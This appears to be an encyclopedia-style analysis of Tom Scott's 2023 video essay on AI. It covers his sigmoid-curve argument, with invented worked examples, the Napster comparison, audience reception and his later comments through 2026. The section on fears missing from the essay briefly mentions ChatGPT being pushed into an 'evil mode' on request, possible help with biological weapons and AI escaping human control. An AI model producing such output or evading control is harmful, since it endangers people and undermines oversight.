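Birchtree's blog post *Tom Scott on AI in February 2023* (2026) imagines Scott's reaction as "uh oh, that's already as good as me". The conversation doesn't fully support that, since Scott corrected ChatGPT several times and it never needed to correct him. But a helper can threaten someone's livelihood without being as good as they are if it is much cheaper and good enough after a few corrections, which Scott could make in English.

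The essay was also about age and comfort. According to Birchtree, Scott said he had lived through the last couple of technical revolutions, coped well and grown comfortable with the result. He admitted he had complained for years that nothing had really changed since smartphones arrived, and said, "Maybe I should have been careful what I wished for."

The earlier upheaval he had in mind was Napster, a service launched in 1999 that let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. It upset the music business within a couple of years. Scott was 14 or 15 then and had nothing to lose from it. By February 2023 he was 37 or 38 and had a successful career built on the internet as it was at that time.

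Birchtree quotes a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams that fits these dates closely. Adams said that people find anything invented between their 15th and 35th birthdays exciting, and anything later "against the natural order of things". On this view, Scott's dread reflects his age and is very little evidence about ChatGPT. He seems to have partly conceded the point by talking so much about his comfortable position. But the joke can't settle whether an invention is disruptive, since plenty of record executives who were over 35 in 1999 were right to worry.

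### Three places on a curve

Scott said that new technologies tend to follow a sigmoid curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. He said nobody could tell how far along the curve ChatGPT was, and he did not claim to know that another Napster had arrived. The Scholarly Kitchen sets out his three cases. If AI was near the end of the curve, little would change, and people would use it to improve what they already did. If it was in the middle, they would get some great new tools. If it was only at the start, everything was about to change for a huge number of professions, as it had for music.

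Scott's experience with the script fitted all three. A program that can fix a mail archive might be nearly as good as such programs will ever get, or it might be a crude early model. Mathematics shows that this uncertainty is more than a lack of expertise. The standard formula for a sigmoid is

f(t) = K/(1 + e^(-r(t - m)))

Here t is time and f(t) is the technology's level at that time. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The parameter r sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the midpoint, the time when the technology reaches half its ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718.

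The following example is this reference's own, with invented numbers. Two technologies both have r = 1. The first has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint of 5, and the second has a ceiling of 1000 and a midpoint of 7.30.

| Time t | Ceiling 100, midpoint 5 | Ceiling 1000, midpoint 7.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 91 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 |

At t = 2 the two curves are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By t = 10 one is more than nine times as high as the other, so early progress cannot show how high the ceiling is.

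This is because, long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the formula is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The formula then almost exactly equals K × e^(-rm) × e^(rt), which is exponential growth from a starting value of K × e^(-rm). An observer can measure that starting value but can't work out K and m separately. A ceiling ten times as high looks the same if the midpoint comes ln(10)/r later, or about 2.30 when r is 1, which is why the second midpoint is 7.30.

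The uncertainty doesn't last forever. Between t = 4 and t = 5, the first technology grows by a factor of less than 1.9 and the second by almost 2.6, so someone with regular, accurate measurements would see the first curve bending by then. Scott's argument is therefore strongest for a technology near the start of its curve. He didn't have such measurements, only a handful of tests of different programs over five years.

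He also didn't say what the curve was supposed to measure. A test score can level off at 100% while the program taking the test keeps improving. The effect on jobs need not follow the curve either. Even if ChatGPT had never improved after February 2023, millions of people would still have had to find out what it was good for, and that could have changed many professions over the following decade. Being at the top of the curve would therefore not be enough to produce Scott's first case, in which little changes.

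*Corrections and Clarifications* (Scott, 2023) lists significant errors in Scott's videos, and in September 2023 it had no entry for this one. The video's main argument would be hard to prove wrong, because its three cases cover almost everything that could happen. That makes the argument a poor forecast, but Scott was using it to explain why he couldn't make one.

### One curve or several

A more serious objection is that a technology may not follow a single sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts that all growth levels off eventually, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. But he points out that the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each one improved until it reached its limits, then engineers replaced it with something better. The record stalled at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody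 had enough reason to develop another successor.

Someone who saw the performance of propeller aircraft level off and concluded that flight had reached its limit would have been right only about propellers. A second invented example combines the first technology from the table with another that has a ceiling of 900 and a midpoint of 15. Their combined level rises only from 96 to 105 between t = 8 and t = 10, so progress seems to be over, but the level is 893 at t = 17.

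A new curve is not guaranteed, though. When users of the forum Hacker News discussed Alexander's essay, one commenter gave nails as a counterexample. Nails once accounted for about half a percent of the American economy. A series of inventions cut their cost by more than 90%, but the inventions stopped in the middle of the 20th century, and nails have become slightly more expensive since. The commenter concluded that forecasters have to predict whether a new sigmoid will begin, which is much harder than predicting that the present one will end.

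Forecasters have a poor record even at the easier task. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, which summarizes Alexander's essay, mentions solar power forecasts that have been too low year after year. It also mentions a Wharton business school paper that fitted a sigmoid to data on the length of tasks AI could complete, just before the next model came out.

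By 2026 researchers had enough data to compare curves properly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several to four measures of AI progress, then checked how well each predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This looks more like a new technology than an improvement to an existing one. The acceleration also rules out the most comfortable of Scott's cases, that AI was already near its ceiling in February 2023.

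Scott's conclusion still holds despite the objection, but his picture of a single curve needs changing. If there are several curves, change may continue after one levels off, so "the end" is the most worrying of his three positions to be wrong about.

### Does Napster fit?

The blog post *How much will AI change our world?* (2023) makes the best case for the comparison. Napster is long gone, but it led to a new internet, while record labels and governments struggled to keep up. Scott's fear did not depend on ChatGPT lasting either, because if OpenAI failed, other companies could still sell what it had shown to be possible, just as legal streaming services later sold the convenience that Napster's users had discovered. The legal confusion is also similar, as Scott's note about his own script shows.

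But Napster is an odd example of a technology at the start of its curve. Compressed music files and home internet connections already existed. Napster combined them in a way that made copying easy, and the upheaval came from how quickly people started using it. This suggests that a fairly mature technology can cause a Napster moment, which makes Scott's cases harder to tell apart.

The two inventions also threatened different people. Napster distributed songs that musicians had already made. This hurt sales of copies, but someone still had to make the music, whereas ChatGPT did some of the making itself. If it had only helped people share Scott's old scripts without paying him, the parallel would be closer, and he would probably have been less frightened.

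Hindsight also makes any comparison with Napster sound alarming, because everyone now knows that Napster mattered. People were excited about Yo too, the app that Scott mocked with Emojli, so excitement about a new product is weak evidence that it will be another Napster. Scott had better evidence because ChatGPT had done a real job for him, but one job is a small sample.

### Fears missing from the essay

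In their summaries of the essay, The Scholarly Kitchen, Birchtree and *How much will AI change our world?* describe a fear of upheaval in work and daily life. None of the summaries mentions AI escaping human control, criminals misusing it or a few companies owning it.

People were already arguing about the first two. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson wrote that people had been contacting him for months to say that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were risking the future of humanity. They asked what hope there was for later models if OpenAI couldn't stop ChatGPT from going into an "evil mode" on request. They also argued that even a model that wouldn't destroy the world itself might help somebody build a biological weapon. In May 2023, Gizmodo reported, more than 350 technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

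Scott knew about such dangers, as Earworm and his deepfake video show, and he reasonably left them out of a personal story about an email script. But they affect the three cases, because if the worst outcomes include catastrophe, the start of the curve could lead to something much worse than a Napster moment, and someone who is uncertain has more reason to take precautions.

The question of ownership is closer to Scott's story about Napster. Napster weakened the record companies' control over music, at least for a while. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and the company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. In *I tried using AI. It scared me*, a discussion of the video on the forum Tildes, one viewer complained that large corporations already controlled the technology, and another replied that anyone could download the image generator Stable Diffusion.

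Scott had been warning about dependence on platforms for a decade, and his postscript contains a small example of it. The other program, which ChatGPT had written quickly and well, would keep working only as long as Twitter maintained its interface for outside software. Scott described that interface as "now-deprecated", meaning that it was being phased out.

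## Audience, reception and later statements, 2023 to 2026

### Subscribers and views

Scott's channel was already very large when he posted the ChatGPT essay. Eleven months later, Willison (2024) wrote in *1st January 2024* that it had over 6 million subscribers. It had 6.6 million in March 2026 and 6.75 million that November, when Scott's five channels together had about 8.16 million subscribers and 2.12 billion views.

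| Channel, November 2026 | Subscribers | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Scott | 6.75 million | 1.97 billion |
| Tom Scott plus | 832,000 | 57.0 million |
| Matt and Tom | 252,000 | 49.7 million |
| The Technical Difficulties | 178,000 | 8.7 million |
| Lateral with Tom Scott | 155,000 | 33.7 million |

The 8.16 million are subscriptions, not people, and many fans presumably follow more than one channel. Keeping a subscription also takes no effort. Tom Scott plus, a channel of collaborations, ran only from 2021 to 2022, according to Scott's website, yet it still has 832,000 subscribers.

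The view totals are also hard to interpret. They cover hundreds of subjects and don't show how many people watched "Welcome to Life", the Earworm story or the 2023 essay, or how many finished them. One of the channel's videos, two and a half hours of unedited footage of garlic bread flying in space that Scott called "blatant filler", got almost 8 million views, according to Tubefilter's *After 10 years of teaching the internet*.

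YouTube also changed how it counts views on 24 August 2026. It now records a view as soon as playback starts, as IBTimes UK's *YouTube View Counts Set to Climb From August 24* (2026) reported. Most people in the business believed that someone previously had to watch an ordinary video for roughly 30 seconds. The November totals therefore mix two kinds of view, and Scott's autumn 2026 videos will look more popular than older ones that the same number of people watched for 30 seconds.

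Nobody appears to have studied whether Scott's videos changed what people think about AI or platforms. Some evidence, such as the VoiceTube and Curmudgucation posts about his video on ambiguous sentences, suggests that teachers and learners use his videos, but it doesn't measure their influence. ChatGPT was widely covered in the news in early 2023, so many viewers would have changed their minds about AI that spring even without Scott's videos. A proper test would be to show the essay to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' opinions some weeks later.

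### What viewers made of the essay

Forum replies are the next best evidence, but they are only examples. The people who write them care enough about technology to argue about it online, and many are programmers, so they aren't representative of the millions of viewers.

Some viewers shared Scott's dread, and one thought he had put it very nicely. Another, who worked in higher education, could already see from their students how easily they might be left behind, but was also rather excited. Others raised worries that weren't in the essay. One expected forums to need a badge for certified humans, and another was terrified that an AI with general abilities could turn harmful before anyone noticed. A programmer felt dread "for very different reasons" after imagining letting members of the public use a language model to write code that would run on the programmer's own systems.

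Others were eager for the change. A viewer close to Scott's age had discussed sigmoid curves and the early internet with a friend at New Year, and they had agreed that upheaval was coming and mostly looked forward to it. This viewer suggested that reactions might differ because people fear change in proportion to how satisfied they are with their current situation. A successful presenter who travels the world to film interesting places has a lot to lose, while someone hoping to improve their life may see an opportunity. One enthusiast was planning to quit their job and start an AI company with their best friend, hoping to retire early.

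That explanation is better than the Douglas Adams joke about age, because it accounts for disagreement between people of the same age. It still doesn't establish who is right, because the viewer with the start-up plan had as strong a motive for optimism as Scott had for pessimism.

A third group of viewers expected companies to take the gains from language models. The viewer who made this case most fully had once believed that the internet would spread knowledge and weaken old hierarchies. The viewer argued that corporations had taken over the internet and used it to get rich, and that they would do the same with language models. Employers could save enormous amounts on wages, on this view, and nothing in the economic system would pass the savings on to anyone else. Unlike Scott, who worried that the tools would upset the world he knew, this viewer worried that they would entrench the people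 already in charge of it.

Then there were the unimpressed. One viewer said that ChatGPT and image generators did old things in a slightly new way, and that people did them better. Machine learning seemed more valuable to this viewer where it did what people can't, as in engineering design or logistics. Somebody replied that a tool can be mostly good enough and still cause plenty of disruption if it is ten thousand times faster and cheaper than a person. Scott's own script supports the reply, since ChatGPT was a worse programmer than he was and he used its code anyway. (Another viewer was unimpressed mainly with Scott, having worked out the Gmail label problem six years earlier.)

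On a second forum, the opening post of *Tom Scott—"Artificial Intelligence: I Have Seen the Future and It Scared Me"* raised much the same question as Scott. It compared guessing the winners and losers from AI with guessing them for the internet in 1992 or smartphones in 2008. The first person to reply said AI would matter most for making programming far simpler, and less for the text it produced. Another contributor had sat in on early political discussions about AI and kept track of who spoke. Interest groups took about 60% of the time and professional politicians 35%, leaving under 5% for people who understood the technology and wanted to do some good with it. Someone else pointed out that if everyone has a bot write their messages, somebody still has to read them.

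Three years later, the blogger at Birchtree judged that the essay had held up impressively well, mainly because Scott had admitted that nobody knew how far along the curve AI was. The blogger also noted that Scott had been using GPT-3.5, a model that no one in 2026 would trust to find typos. That makes Scott's reaction look more perceptive, since he foresaw the disruption from such a weak model.

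Birchtree also objected, though to a wider public than Scott, that people seem to want technology to improve and be interesting without changing anything, and that they treat whatever makes someone more productive as bad. The objection has some merit, and Scott had more or less admitted as much when he said he should have been careful what he wished for. But it overlooks who loses out. A programmer can be delighted with a cheap assistant and still object to losing half their clients to it without being inconsistent. The inconsistency would lie only in demanding faster progress and then complaining that it had arrived, which is roughly what Scott caught himself doing.

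### A break and a return

When Scott introduced the essay, he wondered how long YouTube would remain his platform. He stopped his weekly videos less than a year later, but he gave other reasons. On 1 January 2024, ten years to the minute after the first one, he posted "After ten years, it's time to stop making videos". He had begun by holding his phone at arm's length and talking for 90 seconds. He never missed a week, and by the end, he said, there was "nothing in my life right now except work". He felt he couldn't keep up the quality on his own, and hiring staff would have meant becoming a manager, a job he thought was beyond his skills.

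Scott told the *Guardian* that week that other people who made long videos were also cutting back as their views and advertising income fell. He predicted "difficult years" for them because of competition from other kinds of video and from "junk zero-effort generative AI channels".

The economics of such channels make this plausible, because a video that costs almost nothing to generate can make a profit from an audience too small to cover a film-maker's train fare. Thousands of these videos can take up viewers' time even if none is better than a good factual video, and a recommendation algorithm based on viewing time does not reward research, as Scott's 2019 talk implied. Scott offered no figures, though, and the channels he had in mind were only one of several pressures.

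He kept up his podcast, Lateral, and a weekly newsletter of links. On 11 June 2025 he reappeared on his main channel to say it was "time to come home" with a new series, according to Dexerto's *Tom Scott makes surprising return to YouTube* (2025). "Tom Scott: England" began on 23 March 2026. To make its 41 episodes, he spent about two months driving around England's historic counties and filmed something interesting in each. The episodes come out weekly on Nebula, a subscription streaming service, and are free on YouTube a week later. Scott (2026) explained in *New project! also a race across London! also a duck impression* that he filmed on location without a script and told the story in a studio afterwards.

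Scott travelled alone, but producers organised the trip and a team edited the footage, so he had accepted some of the help that he had ruled out two years earlier. On launch day he called the series perhaps the best he had ever been part of. He added in *The new series launches!* (Scott, 2026) that "the world of online video has changed since I left", but didn't say how.

The arrangement with Nebula gives Scott a second outlet, which matters to someone who had spent a decade warning about dependence on platforms. On his website, he asks to be called a "presenter" or "broadcaster" rather than a "YouTuber", partly because most of his work is not on YouTube and partly because he doesn't want a description tied to one corporation. But his YouTube channel has 6.75 million subscriptions, and he used it to tell most of his audience that he was back.

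### Later remarks on AI

Since the essay, Scott has mostly written about AI in his newsletter, a few sentences at a time. In *A final video! an ejector seat! and puns*, the issue that announced his break, Scott (2024) recommended an article on AI by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, which he found both interesting and "a little bit scary".

His most substantial comment came seven weeks later, after OpenAI announced Sora, a program that generates video. In *A daredevil trick; a bus debunk; and more ducks!* (Scott, 2024), he wrote that technical people and fellow video makers were reacting as he had to text models a year before, feeling that a big change was coming and that the future was getting stranger and harder to predict. The non-technical people he asked were unmoved. They had seen Marvel films and a new Billy Joel music video that made the singer look decades younger, so they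 thought computers could already do that. The public doesn't see the many underpaid effects artists behind such pictures, so a machine that replaces them doesn't seem new. Scott expected this to change within a couple of years, once anybody could use video generators as easily as ChatGPT.

This usefully corrects the essay. Scott had been frightened because he knew what writing the email script would normally involve. Someone who had never written one might have assumed, as the Marvel audience did, that computers could already do it. If so, the people least alarmed by a new tool may be those who know least about the work it does, and public calm is poor evidence that little is changing.

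Scott ended the comment with technology reviewer Marques Brownlee's remark that this was the worst the technology would ever look. That is almost certainly true, but it would be just as true of a technology that had nearly stopped improving, because a sigmoid curve never goes down.

The same newsletter mentioned that Transport for London was experimenting with AI at a Tube station. Scott said it sounded like either an Orwellian dystopia or Silicon Valley rubbish, and was probably a little of both. He suspected that such projects, though less splashy than Sora, might have far wider effects.

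By April he had an example of the low-effort material he had predicted. Somebody had released an AI-generated rude novelty song on Spotify and YouTube Music, as any independent musician would, and it had passed a million views. In *Skateboards! circling flames! and rude songs*, Scott (2024) said he had "absolutely no idea" whether this was legal, ethical or within anyone's terms of service, and that he expected thousands of "zero-effort copycats". He also found the song funny, liked its harmonies, and noted that people had been recording filthy comic songs without AI since the blues.

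He has been pleased with some of the duller uses. In May 2025 he noticed that YouTube had improved its automatic captions. In *A video that's also a game, and bouncing balls*, Scott (2025) rated them as good as a live transcriber's, and perhaps better, for a single speaker of American English. That month, automatic subtitle translation also let him follow a Chinese video about building a typewriter. Three months later, in *Waggles, warlocks, and three videos I'd never usually have clicked on*, Scott (2025) reported that the video's makers now filmed every spoken part twice, in Chinese and in English, instead of relying on YouTube's features for multiple languages. He thought they were almost certainly right to do so.

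Scott has stayed neutral on AI catastrophe, a subject missing from the summaries of his 2023 essay. In June 2026 he recommended a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had turned almost entirely to AI safety, and disclosed that it had once sponsored him. In *A trebuchet, and a great magic trick*, Scott (2026) called the organisation's change of focus "either entirely appropriate or ridiculously overblown", depending on the reader's view of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He praised the video's props and storytelling but did not give his own view of artificial general intelligence.

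In 2020 Scott laughed at GPT-2 for losing track of a suitcase, but he now writes instructions for language models. His website has an experimental section for "researchers, scrapers, and LLMs", which he last updated in March 2026. In several paragraphs of ordinary English, he tells automated tools which Tom Scott he is, what to call him and where to send enquiries. He also asks them to leave him off lists of people to contact unless they are certain he is a good match, and warns that he generally marks AI-written outreach as spam. The instructions are largely meant to protect his inbox from people who use these tools.

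### Where AI stands on the curve

Scott said in 2023 that nobody could tell whether AI was near the start, the middle or the end of its curve. The best evidence since then comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures their "time horizons" on largely software tasks, the kind of work that had scared him. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

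METR has found that time horizons double within months. This finding and the acceleration that Epoch AI measured mean that AI was far from the end of the curve in February 2023, at least for programming.

It is much harder to say whether it is now in the middle or still near the start. On a sigmoid, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that time horizons follow one such curve and began by doubling every 6 months. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time would have risen only to 6.7 months, which would be easy to miss. At half the ceiling, it would be 12 months, and people would notice. Rapid doubling therefore suggests that the ceiling is some way off, but it can't show whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a thousand times higher.

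The measure also sets a low standard for paid work, because it requires success only half the time. If a model with a time horizon of 10 hours were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, it would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under nine minutes. Real failures are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but the calculation shows that the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the reliability a customer needs. Scott didn't need much reliability for his email script, because he could read the code and test it safely before running it on his archive.

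Software is also unusually easy to assess because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Much professional work has no such test, so progress on it is harder to measure.

A time horizon does not translate directly into lost jobs, which also depend on prices, laws, customers and how much of the work consists of tasks like METR's. A freelance web developer, as Scott used to be, spends much of the week on such tasks, while a presenter also has to do a different kind of work, such as finding someone willing to let a stranger take a sledgehammer to a 142-year-old bell.
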